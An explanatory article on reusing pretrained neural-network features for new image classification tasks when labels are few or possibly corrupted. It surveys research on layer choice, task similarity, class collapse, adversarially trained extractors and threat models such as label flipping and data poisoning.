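# Reusing deep features for new classification tasks when labels are few or corrupted

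## The problem: a new task, few labels and uncertain trust

Transfer learning means training a machine-learning model on one task and reusing part of it for another. In image classification, the field that supplies most of the evidence, the reused part is usually most of a neural network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. The user then trains a small new classifier on the labelled examples available for the new task. A few hundred or a few thousand examples can be enough, whereas training a whole network might take a million. But the user now depends on labels, images and a network that may each come from strangers, and any of these may be faulty, either by accident or because someone tampered with them.

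### Layers, features and linear classifiers

A neural network for images takes in pixel values and computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the last layer's output agrees with the labels on most of the training examples.

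The numbers that a late layer of a network computes for a photograph are that photograph's *features*. They form a list, often one or two thousand numbers long, that can be used in place of the pixels. The part of the network that turns pixels into this list is the *feature extractor*, or encoder. Early layers of different networks tend to compute much the same things. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) observed that the first layer of a network trained on natural images almost always detects edges at various angles and blobs of colour, whatever the training objective. In the last layer of a network that sorts images into 500 classes, by contrast, each of the 500 outputs belongs to one class and has no obvious use elsewhere. Yosinski and colleagues call features that also serve other tasks *general* and features tied to the original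 task *specific*.

A *linear classifier* is about the simplest classifier that can be applied to features. For two classes, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the total. With $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$, the rule is "dog" when $w \cdot h(x) + b > 0$ and "fish" otherwise. With more classes, each class gets its own weights, and the classifier picks the class with the highest total. Logistic regression, support vector machines and least-squares fitting choose $w$ and $b$ differently, but in their basic form they all produce a rule of this kind. Such a rule can only divide the space of features with a flat surface, so the extractor must already place the dogs and the fish on different sides of one.

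The last layer of an ordinary classification network is a linear classifier on the features below it, so the simplest form of transfer is to replace that layer and train the replacement on the new task. The original task is the *source task*, and the new task is the *target task*. If the weights of the other layers stay fixed during this training, the features are *frozen* and the new layer is a *linear probe*. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, point out that training only the new layer amounts to logistic regression on the features.

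*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) uses a typical current set-up. The extractor is a network pretrained on ImageNet, up to its next-to-last layer. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. The researchers compute features for every target image, subtract the average, corrupt a chosen fraction of the target labels at random and fit a logistic regression, the probe, to the result. The extractor is not trained on the corrupted labels, so they can damage only the probe's weights.

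The alternative is *fine-tuning*, in which the extractor keeps training on the target task. Yosinski and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb. When the target set is small and the network has many weights, fine-tuning may overfit, meaning that the network fits chance details of the training examples and does worse on new ones, so people often leave the features frozen. With more target data, fine-tuning can improve on the frozen features.

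### The running case: Dogfish

Koh and Liang drew the Dogfish data set from ImageNet to study how single training examples influence a model's predictions. It has 900 training images and 300 test images each of dogs and fish. They chose the two animals because they contrast starkly, though one training image shows both and so has no clear label. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) also uses 900 training images per class, but its test set has 698 dogs and 401 fish, so accuracy figures from different papers should be compared with care.

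The features vary as well. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, represent each image by 2,048 numbers from a neural network. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, trained their own extractor, a standard design called ResNet-50, on ImageNet after removing every image with a dog or fish label. A network trained on all of ImageNet has already learned from labelled dogs and fish, so the "new" task is hardly new to it. Removing those images brings the experiment closer to the situation of someone whose classes appear in no public collection.

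Eighteen hundred images are far too few to train a deep network well from scratch; a ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights. Even a linear probe has more weights than there are training examples. *Poison Frogs!* counts 2,048 weights and 1,801 examples (the 1,800 images and one planted by the attacker). With more weights than examples, and as long as no image appears twice, some choice of weights fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

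In the running example, someone has these 1,800 images and has reason to think that an outsider changed some of the labels. In the published experiments, the researchers change the labels themselves. Dogfish is a stand-in, since anyone could check 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish by eye in a day. Corrupted labels are a practical worry when a correct label takes a specialist or when the public supplies labels in bulk. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention spam filters, product recommendations and detectors of fake reviews.

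### Where the features can come from

A feature extractor can come from a related task that has its own labels. For Dogfish, that task is ImageNet without its dogs and fish. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on the other eight digits. An extractor can also be learned without labels. For film reviews, they averaged existing word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from Google News text. In all these cases, the features were made without the target data, so flaws in that data cannot have affected them.

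The source task may also have wrong labels. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) tested the effect by pretraining networks with known amounts of label noise, freezing them and fitting linear probes on a range of target tasks. Noise of 5 or 10% could improve transfer when the target data resembled the source, though more noise hurt it, and transfer to data that differed from the source got steadily worse as noise increased. People who download an extractor rarely know how clean its original labels were, and this result suggests that not knowing matters most when their target data differ from the source.

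Features can also be learned from the target inputs without their labels. In *self-supervised learning*, a network trains on a task that needs no human labels, such as recognising that two altered views (crops, changes of colour) come from the same image. Rosenfeld and colleagues used one such method, SimCLR, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They judged Dogfish too small for deep methods of this kind and instead used an older technique that learns simple patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

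Last, the features can come from the target labels, when the user trains a whole network on them or fine-tunes a borrowed one. A wrong label can then harm both the classifier and the features it relies on. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention this danger only in a parenthesis, but *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) measures the two effects separately. The researchers first trained an image network on clean labels. They then retrained the features on noisy labels with the clean classifier fixed and, in a separate test, retrained the classifier on noisy labels with the clean features fixed. The noisy labels harmed the features much more than the classifier. Part of the difference may be due to size, since the layers that compute features hold nearly all of a network's weights and so most of its capacity to memorise mistakes.

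The damage depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) measures how much information one set of features holds relative to another. In networks with many more weights than they need to fit the data, moderate noise left the features almost as informative as clean labels did, and in small networks noise made them more informative. Only features learned from entirely random labels held less information than random features, which come from an untrained network. Both experiments used random errors, so they don't test errors chosen by an attacker.

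### Accidents and attacks

*Label noise* is wrong labelling by chance or human error. *Label flipping* is an attack in which somebody changes training labels but not the inputs. If 5% of the Dogfish labels are wrong by accident, the 90 errors are spread over both classes and partly cancel out. An attacker who can flip 90 labels can choose the images that most affect one particular prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that many learning algorithms tolerate random noise, but that robustness to chosen flips is harder to achieve in theory and in practice.

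In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) consider a training set $(X, y)$, with inputs $X$ and $n$ labels $y$, in which an attacker may change up to $r$ labels but none of the inputs. A *certificate* for a test image is a number of label changes that provably cannot alter its prediction, whichever labels are changed. It is useful even though the user never sees the clean labels. If no change of up to $r$ labels in the user's training set alters the prediction, and the attacker changed at most $r$, the clean set would have given the same prediction. A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, so experiments report *certified accuracy at r*, the share of test images that the classifier both gets right and certifies against $r$ changes.

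NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "label flipping" more broadly in its terminology for attacks on machine learning, to include adding new examples with wrong labels. The guarantees against label flipping in the research literature assume that the inputs are fixed, so they do not cover added examples.

An attacker can also *insert examples*, choosing both the image and the label. Koh and colleagues note that this may take no more than opening a user account. They let their attacker add up to 3%, or 54 images on Dogfish, and assume the attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, consider an attacker who can insert or remove examples, and count each insertion or removal as one change. A flipped label then counts as two changes (the original example is removed and a mislabelled copy is inserted),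 so certified numbers for label flips are not directly comparable with those for insertions and removals.

In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters training inputs but cannot control their labels, which still look correct to a person. NIST considers this a realistic threat when a separate process assigns the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, and anti-virus software then labels it. Checking labels by hand does not expose the attack because the labels are not wrong.

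A *tampered extractor* is a pretrained network that someone has corrupted, while the target data remain untouched. The supplier may have changed the network's weights, or someone may have poisoned its training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open data sets, web scraping and outside data vendors as sources of poisoned data. Attackers often aim to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when an input carries a pattern they chose. Ordinary test images lack the pattern, so good test accuracy does not rule out a backdoor.

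| Threat | Training inputs | Training labels | Feature extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Trustworthy | Some wrong by chance | Trustworthy if it never used these labels |
| Label flipping | Trustworthy | Up to *r* wrong, chosen by an attacker | Trustworthy if it never used these labels |
| Inserted examples | Some planted | Planted along with the inputs | Trustworthy if it learned from other data |
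| Clean-label poisoning | Some altered | Look correct | Trustworthy if it learned from other data |
| Tampered extractor | Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |

The entries assume one threat at a time and, except in the last row, an honest supplier of any borrowed network. If an attacker can only flip labels, the inputs remain sound without their labels, so Levine and Feizi let every classifier they train learn from all the inputs, even if it may use only a few of the labels. If the attacker can add or alter images, self-supervised training on those images is vulnerable too. A borrowed network avoids both problems but requires trusting whoever made it. Training an extractor on data one controls would remove the need for that trust, but the owner of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish does not have enough data to do so.

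## Which features transfer, and to which tasks

Reusing a trained network's features became common practice after 2013. In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues froze a network trained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to its features for Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. With 30 training images per class, they reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature and did not use ImageNet. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), simple classifiers on the features of OverFeat, another ImageNet network, competed well with specialised systems on a range of recognition tasks. The tests included image retrieval on five data sets.

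Donahue and colleagues also compared features from different layers of their eight-layer network. Features from the sixth layer generally gave accuracy one or two points higher than features from the seventh, the last layer before the output. Features from the fifth layer did much worse than either.

### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski and colleagues measured transfer layer by layer. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. For each *n* from 1 to 7, they then built a new network for B by copying the first *n* layers of the A network, freezing them, and training the remaining layers on B from random starting weights. The original B network classified 62.5% of validation images correctly. If a new network matched that figure, its copied layers were general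 enough for both tasks.

The score could be lower because the copied features are too specific to A, or because the split separates neighbouring layers that developed together during training. In the second case, a new layer 5 that starts from random weights may never learn the settings that suited the old layer 4.

To tell these causes apart, Yosinski and colleagues ran a control in which they froze the first *n* layers of the B network and trained new layers above them on B. The frozen features were learned on B, so any drop in performance must come from splitting the network. Any further drop when the frozen layers come from A must come from features that are too specific to A.

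| Layers copied and frozen | Accuracy with the network's own layers | Accuracy with layers from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| First 3 | Some loss | Slight loss, mainly from the split |
| First 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss, mainly from the split |
| First 6 or 7 | Nearly back to full accuracy | Clear loss, mainly from specific features |

With seven layers frozen, only the last layer is new, so the network is a linear probe. Splitting the network at this point does little harm. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the network trained entirely on B, mostly because the frozen features were learned for other classes.

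When Yosinski and colleagues also trained the copied layers on B, transfer improved accuracy instead of reducing it. Averaged over all seven values of *n*, the fine-tuned networks beat the network trained only on B by 1.6 points, and by 2.1 points when they started with at least five copied layers. Longer training does not explain this, since networks that started with layers copied from a network trained on B, and trained for just as long, improved far less. The gain is surprising because people usually use transfer when they have too few images, and B had 645,000.

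A random split makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, so each half gets six or seven of them, and a network trained on one half already recognises some cats. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With seven layers frozen, the drop in accuracy grew from 8 points to 25.

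Dogfish is probably nearer the easy end of this range. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, 118 of them dogs, so a network trained without the dog images can still learn from the other 12 canine classes.

Even features from the distant half work better than random ones. Earlier researchers had found that small networks with random filters did almost as well on Caltech-101 as those with trained filters. But in the eight-layer network, accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Part of this drop may be a training failure, since Yosinski and colleagues report that the network with three random layers never converged and suggest that other settings might have helped.

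These figures come from one network design, with few repeats because each point took nine and a half days on a graphics processor. They also compare borrowed features with a network that had plenty of target data. A network trained from scratch on few labels would be much weaker. In a separate test on all 1,000 classes, Yosinski and colleagues cut the training set from as many as 1,300 images per class to 250, and accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%. With 100 images per class, accuracy stayed at chance. When labels are few, borrowed features may therefore still be worth using, even if they score 25 points below a network trained on plenty of data.

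### Which layer to use in current networks

Most current language models and many image models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens (parts of words, or square patches of an image) and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists through a series of blocks, usually called layers. Each block first exchanges information between tokens and then processes each token's list separately. Averaging the lists over all tokens, which can be done after any block, gives one set of features for the whole input.

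For language models, the last block is often a poor source of features, though it is the usual choice. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. An intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up.

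Skean and colleagues attribute the better features in middle layers mainly to *autoregressive* training, in which a model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. They say this training makes the middle layers compress the input and drop details that matter little, while the last layers specialise in the prediction itself. Tests of five image transformers on ImageNet fit this explanation. In four of them, trained with labels or by self-supervised methods that do not predict the next patch, the features improved all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, learns by predicting the next patch, and its best features were in the middle layers. But Skean and colleagues also report better intermediate layers in BERT, a language model that is not autoregressive because it sees the whole sentence at once.

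The best layer of Meta's Perception Encoder differed from task to task, although its training involved no next-patch prediction. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained this image network to match pictures with their captions, then froze it and tested its layers on classification, on answering questions about images and on spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. On object detection, an intermediate layer matched DINOv2, a leading self-supervised network, while the last layer did far worse. DINOv2's middle layers also did best on some tasks, such as answering questions about images.

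Bolya and colleagues found that the drop towards the last layers was smaller for tasks closer to the pretraining. They suggest that the last few layers work as a decoder, which turns general features into the particular summary that caption matching needs. The closeness of the task to the pretraining may explain why Skean and colleagues saw no drop in four of their image models, since they tested only on ImageNet, whose ordinary photographs of objects resemble what such models are trained on.

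The largest test so far supports this reading. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to features from 15 image models and nine language models. They took features from eight points in each block, including its output. The best features in the language models were 50% to 70% of the way through the network. In the image models, they were most often in the last block, but usually at a point inside the block rather than at its output.

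In image models, the best features usually come from the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. This part expands the token's list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the list again. The expanded list gave the best features in 65% of the 270 combinations of image model and data set, and the block's ordinary output in 6%. Always using the expanded list from the last block improved on the usual choice in 64% of combinations. For models with about 300 million weights, the average gain was 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model family. The corresponding rule for language models takes features just before the expansion, 60% of the way up the model, and gained 2.4 points on average. The block's ordinary output at the same depth gained less, and for one model it lost a point.

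The possible gain also grew with the distance between the pretraining data and the target. With one DINOv2 model, the best position improved accuracy by 0.1 points on photographs of flowers and by 8.4 points on QuickDraw, a set of hand-drawn doodles. Some of this pattern is built into the measurement, because Odonnat and colleagues measure distance by the error rate of the usual probe, and a probe that is already 99.6% accurate on flowers can gain at most 0.4 points. In a second experiment, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on blurred or noisy ones. The best layer moved lower as the damage increased, a shift that limited room for improvement cannot explain.

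*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis, 2025) also found that features from intermediate layers often work better than those from the next-to-last layer when test data differ from training data. In many cases, a classifier using an earlier layer and no examples of the new kind of data did nearly as well as one using the next-to-last layer and retrained on a few such examples.

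All these gains depend on knowing which position in the network to take features from. Odonnat and colleagues picked each best position by its accuracy on the test set, which a user can't do, and they call the result an upper bound. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) similarly objects that earlier work chose intermediate layers using validation data from the target distribution, which users often lack, and still gained little in vision transformers. The paper attributes the small gains to the similarity between these networks' layers, and proposes combining layers instead of picking one.

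Suspect labels are another reason to choose the layer in advance. If validation accuracy determines the layer, the target labels influence the features, and an attacker who flips labels may be able to change the choice. A certificate that treats the features as fixed would then not cover the whole procedure. The rules of Odonnat and colleagues need no target labels, but the expanded list is generally longer than the ordinary output, so the probe has more weights to fit. For ordinary photographs and a standard image network, the last layer before the classifier remains a reasonable default.

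### What makes two tasks similar

Whether features transfer depends on the labels they were trained with as well as the images. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, trained one network to name the objects in Caltech-101 and another to name the colour of the upper part of the same pictures. They then fine-tuned both on Webcam, a set of object photographs. Pretraining on object names gave much better results than training on Webcam alone, while pretraining on colours gave no improvement.

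Transfer also depends on the images used for pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained three copies of a small network, each on a different data set with the same number of images and classes: handwritten digits, the same digits upside down, and small pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned each copy on 600 photographs of house numbers. Pretraining on upright digits helped a good deal, upside-down digits helped slightly less, and clothing barely helped.

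The table compares training a new classifier on frozen ImageNet features with fine-tuning the whole network, for different target tasks.

| Target data set | Test error, frozen features | Test error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam (objects) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Stanford Cars (models of car) | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| CUB-200 (species of bird) | 35.1% | 21.0% |

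Some tasks are harder than others, so the difference between the columns is a better measure of transfer than either column alone. On Webcam, fine-tuning did not improve on the frozen features. On cars and birds, it removed about two-fifths of the errors, so the frozen features must have missed a good deal of information in the images. Training error did not reveal this because it was close to zero in every row.

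More pretraining doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of food and, at several stages of this training, fine-tuned it to recognise birds. Its accuracy on food kept rising, but its accuracy on birds rose and then fell. They suggest that early training finds general features, while later training adds details, and even noise, specific to the source data. They tested only one pair of tasks, and they fine-tuned the network, so frozen features might behave differently.

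Transfer between two tasks can work better in one direction than the other, although the word "similar" suggests a relation that holds equally both ways. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, trained the same 40-layer design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of animals and objects, and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They then moved each network to the other tasks, froze more and more of its layers, and compared it with a network trained on the target task from the start. Features from the CIFAR sets lost less accuracy on house numbers than house-number features lost on CIFAR. The amount of training data does not explain this difference, since the house-number network had trained on 598,388 images and each CIFAR network on 45,000.

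Fayek and colleagues attribute the difference to the classes. A network must respond to far more kinds of shape and texture to tell animals and vehicles apart than to tell ten digits apart. House numbers may also be easier to classify, so many sets of features could work for them. The researchers also transferred networks between recognising speech and recognising emotion in speech. The early layers again transferred best, and two quite different network designs gave similar results, which suggests that the pair of tasks matters more than the design.

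### Why some new classes merge

These experiments show that the source labels matter, but they don't explain how the labels shape the features. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked this out for a simple two-layer network in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*. The first layer computes the features $F(x) = \sigma(W^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and each column of $W$ holds the weights of one feature. The second layer, with weights $a$, turns the features into a class. All weights start random, and the network takes a single training step. The analysis assumes that the numbers of examples, inputs and features are all large and of similar size.

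Take a source task with two classes of equal size, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Let $X$ hold the $n$ training inputs, one per row, and $y$ their labels. Yoo and colleagues define

$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{n} X^\top y ,$$

which is half the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. They prove that the training step changes the starting weights $W_0$ to approximately

$$W \approx W_0 + c_1\, \beta a^\top ,$$

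where $c_1$ is a constant that depends on $\sigma$. Feature $j$ of a new input $x$, which started as $\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, therefore becomes $\sigma\big(w_j \cdot x + c_1 a_j (\beta \cdot x)\big)$. Everything that training has added depends on $x$ only through the single number $\beta \cdot x$. If two inputs have the same value of $\beta \cdot x$, only the random starting weights can tell them apart.

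Three definitions extend this to new classes. The *train-unseen similarity* of a new class with average input $\mu$ is $\beta \cdot \mu$. Its sign shows on which side of the old decision boundary the class falls, and its size shows how far along the learned direction the class lies. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average features of two new classes, the *cohesion* of the first class is $m_1 \cdot m_1$ and the *separability* of the pair is $-\,m_1 \cdot m_2$, both averaged over the random starting weights. Cohesion measures how strongly the features of a class point in a common direction; it does not directly measure how widely they scatter. Cohesion grows with the size of $\beta \cdot \mu$. Separability grows when the two classes move further out on opposite sides of the old boundary, and shrinks when they do so on the same side.

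An example with invented numbers shows why. Two numbers describe each image, and the source task is to tell cats, which average $(1, 0)$, from lorries, which average $(-1, 0)$. Then $\beta = (1, 0)$, so the network has learned to use the first number and ignore the second. The example also has three new classes.

| New class | Average input | $\beta \cdot \mu$ | Side of the old boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
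| Foxes | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | Cats |
| Wolves | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | Cats |
| Buses | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | Lorries |

To a first approximation, the learned part of a class's average features is proportional to $\beta \cdot \mu$. Leaving out a constant factor, the cohesion of foxes is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The separability of foxes and buses is $-(0.8 \times -0.8) = 0.64$, so the learned features keep them apart. The separability of foxes and wolves is $-0.64$, so the features of foxes overlap with those of wolves as much as with those of other foxes. Foxes and wolves differ clearly in the second number, but the features didn't learn it because it wasn't needed to tell cats from lorries.

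With more source classes, each pair of classes contributes its own direction. A source class that differed from cats in the second number would supply a direction that separates foxes from wolves, but a class that differed only in a third property, in which foxes and wolves are alike, would not help. This fits what Fayek and colleagues found, since ten digit classes supply fewer useful directions than a varied set of object classes.

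Yoo and colleagues tested these predictions on standard image networks with four data sets: cars, birds, products and clothing. They trained on some of the classes in a set and tested on the rest. Their score, Recall@1, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in the feature space belongs to the same class. These are the results for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights:

| Trained on | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
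|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 92.7% | 19.8% | 42.0% | 22.4% |
| Birds | 43.9% | 64.1% | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Products | 49.9% | 28.7% | 63.8% | 36.6% |
| Clothing | 24.5% | 14.8% | 54.5% | 86.7% |

Training on the same kind of thing gave the best score in every column of the table, and in 29 of 32 comparisons overall. Two of the three exceptions involved birds and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, where every score was below 10%. Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other, as Fayek and colleagues describe. The clothing network reached 85% of the products network's score on products, but the products network reached only 42% of the clothing network's score on clothing.

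Adding unrelated classes had mixed effects. A smaller network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch on 98 classes of car, scored 27.0% on new cars. Adding 40 vehicle classes from ImageNet raised the score to 44.9%, but adding all 1,000 ImageNet classes raised it to only 31.6%. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the related classes produce the improvement and the rest bring no clear advantage. Their results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch support this less clearly, because adding all of ImageNet gave the best average score on three of the four test sets.

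They also tested merging directly. When a trained network assigned several new classes mostly to the same old class, they kept one of the new classes and dropped the others, then compared the score with the score after dropping the same number of classes at random. Removing the duplicates raised Recall@1 by an average of 2.31 points more than random removal, and beat it in about 83% of the comparisons. (The paper's appendix also gives an average of 1.73, but its detailed results average 2.31.) The effect is in the expected direction but modest, which suggests that real networks keep many differences that the simple theory predicts they would lose.

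The theory covers two-layer networks and one training step. In simulations with three or four layers, separability sometimes fell when the train-unseen similarity was very high, which the theory does not predict. Recall@1 also uses no labels to adapt to the new classes. A linear probe does, and it can give a large weight to a weak feature that distinguishes foxes from wolves. A probe can therefore sometimes separate merged classes, but it has to rely on weaker features, which could make it more sensitive to a few wrong labels.

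The Dogfish user can check for merging before fitting anything. If the extractor comes from a network trained with labels, its original last layer still assigns any image to one of the source classes. A few dozen images that the user has labelled personally are enough for the check. If the layer assigns most of the dogs to classes like wolves and foxes, and most of the fish to other sea creatures, the network has probably learned a direction that separates them. If it assigns both to the same few classes, another extractor may be a better choice. The check doesn't apply to self-supervised networks because they have no source classes.

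## Choosing a feature extractor when labels are clean

Suppose for now that all 1,800 Dogfish labels are correct. The user still has to choose an extractor from the many pretrained networks available. The oldest shortcut is to pick the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy. This works well when the networks were trained with the same settings, but much less well for networks as their developers released them.

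### Accuracy on the source task

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They used 12 target data sets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. They fitted a logistic regression to each network's frozen features and, in a separate test, fine-tuned each network. They averaged the results as log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an accuracy of $p$, because a gain of one point means much more at 98% than at 50%. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average target accuracy was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning.

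For this comparison they retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used the published versions instead, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training settings, including *label smoothing*, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, and *dropout*, which switches off random features during training. The four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed average transfer accuracy by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

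The rule holds better among recent networks than this suggests. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to nine large image networks from several research groups. The networks rank in almost the same order by ImageNet accuracy as by average accuracy on 12 smaller data sets; the only change is that one network moves from fourth to second place. The order changes more on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, where SigLIP 2 drops from second to seventh. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a reasonable basis for discarding weak networks, but it doesn't reliably show which strong network will do best on a particular task.

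### Class collapse

A setting that improves ImageNet accuracy can make the features worse. To find out why, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, some of which were the standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, with an addition such as dropout. They then fitted linear probes for eight target data sets.

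Their explanation depends on how tightly the features of one class cluster. The *cosine similarity* of two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the distance between two images is one minus the similarity of their features, then *class separation* is

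$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average distance between images of any classes. At $R^2 = 1$, all images of a class have features pointing in exactly the same direction.

| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
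| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 92.0% |
| With label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 72.7% | 92.9% |
| With dropout | 77.5% | 0.46 | 54.7% | 72.6% | 92.6% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 62.0% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 39.8% | 84.7% |

Of the nine losses, the standard loss had the lowest ImageNet accuracy but produced the best features for most tasks. Losses that separated the classes more tended to produce features that transferred less well, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average transfer accuracy.

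ImageNet has a class called "sports car", and a network can classify it perfectly while giving every sports car the same features. This helps, because it leaves a wide gap between sports cars and everything else. But the classes in Stanford Cars are exact models, and a probe can't recover a difference the features no longer contain. This loss of detail within a class is called *class collapse*. It resembles the merging of foxes and wolves in the theory of Yoo and colleagues.

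The correlation across nine losses could have some other cause, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.24 to 0.63 to 0.77, and a probe's accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 38.6% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy was 77.6% at both 0.05 and 0.08, so a user comparing only ImageNet accuracy would miss the 13-point difference on cars.

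The pets column is the exception, because slightly more separation gave slightly better results there. Of the 37 cat and dog breeds in that data set, 25 are ImageNet classes. Collapse helps when the target classes are the source classes and hurts when they are finer or different. The Dogfish user whose extractor never saw labelled dogs or fish has target classes that differ from the source classes, though telling dogs from fish needs far less detail than telling car models apart.

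If the published network was trained with an unhelpful loss, users can take features from an earlier layer or fine-tune the network. The nine kinds of network differed only in roughly the last third of their layers, so features from an earlier layer may not have collapsed. Fine-tuning changes those same last layers and removes most of the difference. After fine-tuning, the average accuracy for the nine losses was between 85.1% and 86.4%. These experiments used mid-sized networks trained on ImageNet, and the researchers suggest that larger data sets with more detailed labels might weaken the effect.

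### Adversarially trained networks

Some networks with clearly lower ImageNet accuracy have better features. An *adversarial example* is an image with a small change, often invisible, that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by training on the worst such change to each image instead of on the image itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

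Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $\delta$ for the change to image $x$, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the network more robust and usually less accurate.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the frozen features of robust and ordinary networks on 12 data sets. The robust networks did at least as well on all of them. Their accuracy was 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR-10, 81.2% against 60.1% on CIFAR-100, and 51.4% against 44.5% on cars. On textures, flowers and pets the two were practically equal. ImageNet accuracy still mattered when robustness was held constant. Among six network designs trained with $\varepsilon = 3$, it explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy.

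The best $\varepsilon$ was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other data sets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best $\varepsilon$ depends on how fine the differences between classes are. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, so the differences between classes are coarse and remain after large changes to the image. When the researchers shrank the images of the other data sets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the effect of $\varepsilon$ became much more similar across data sets.

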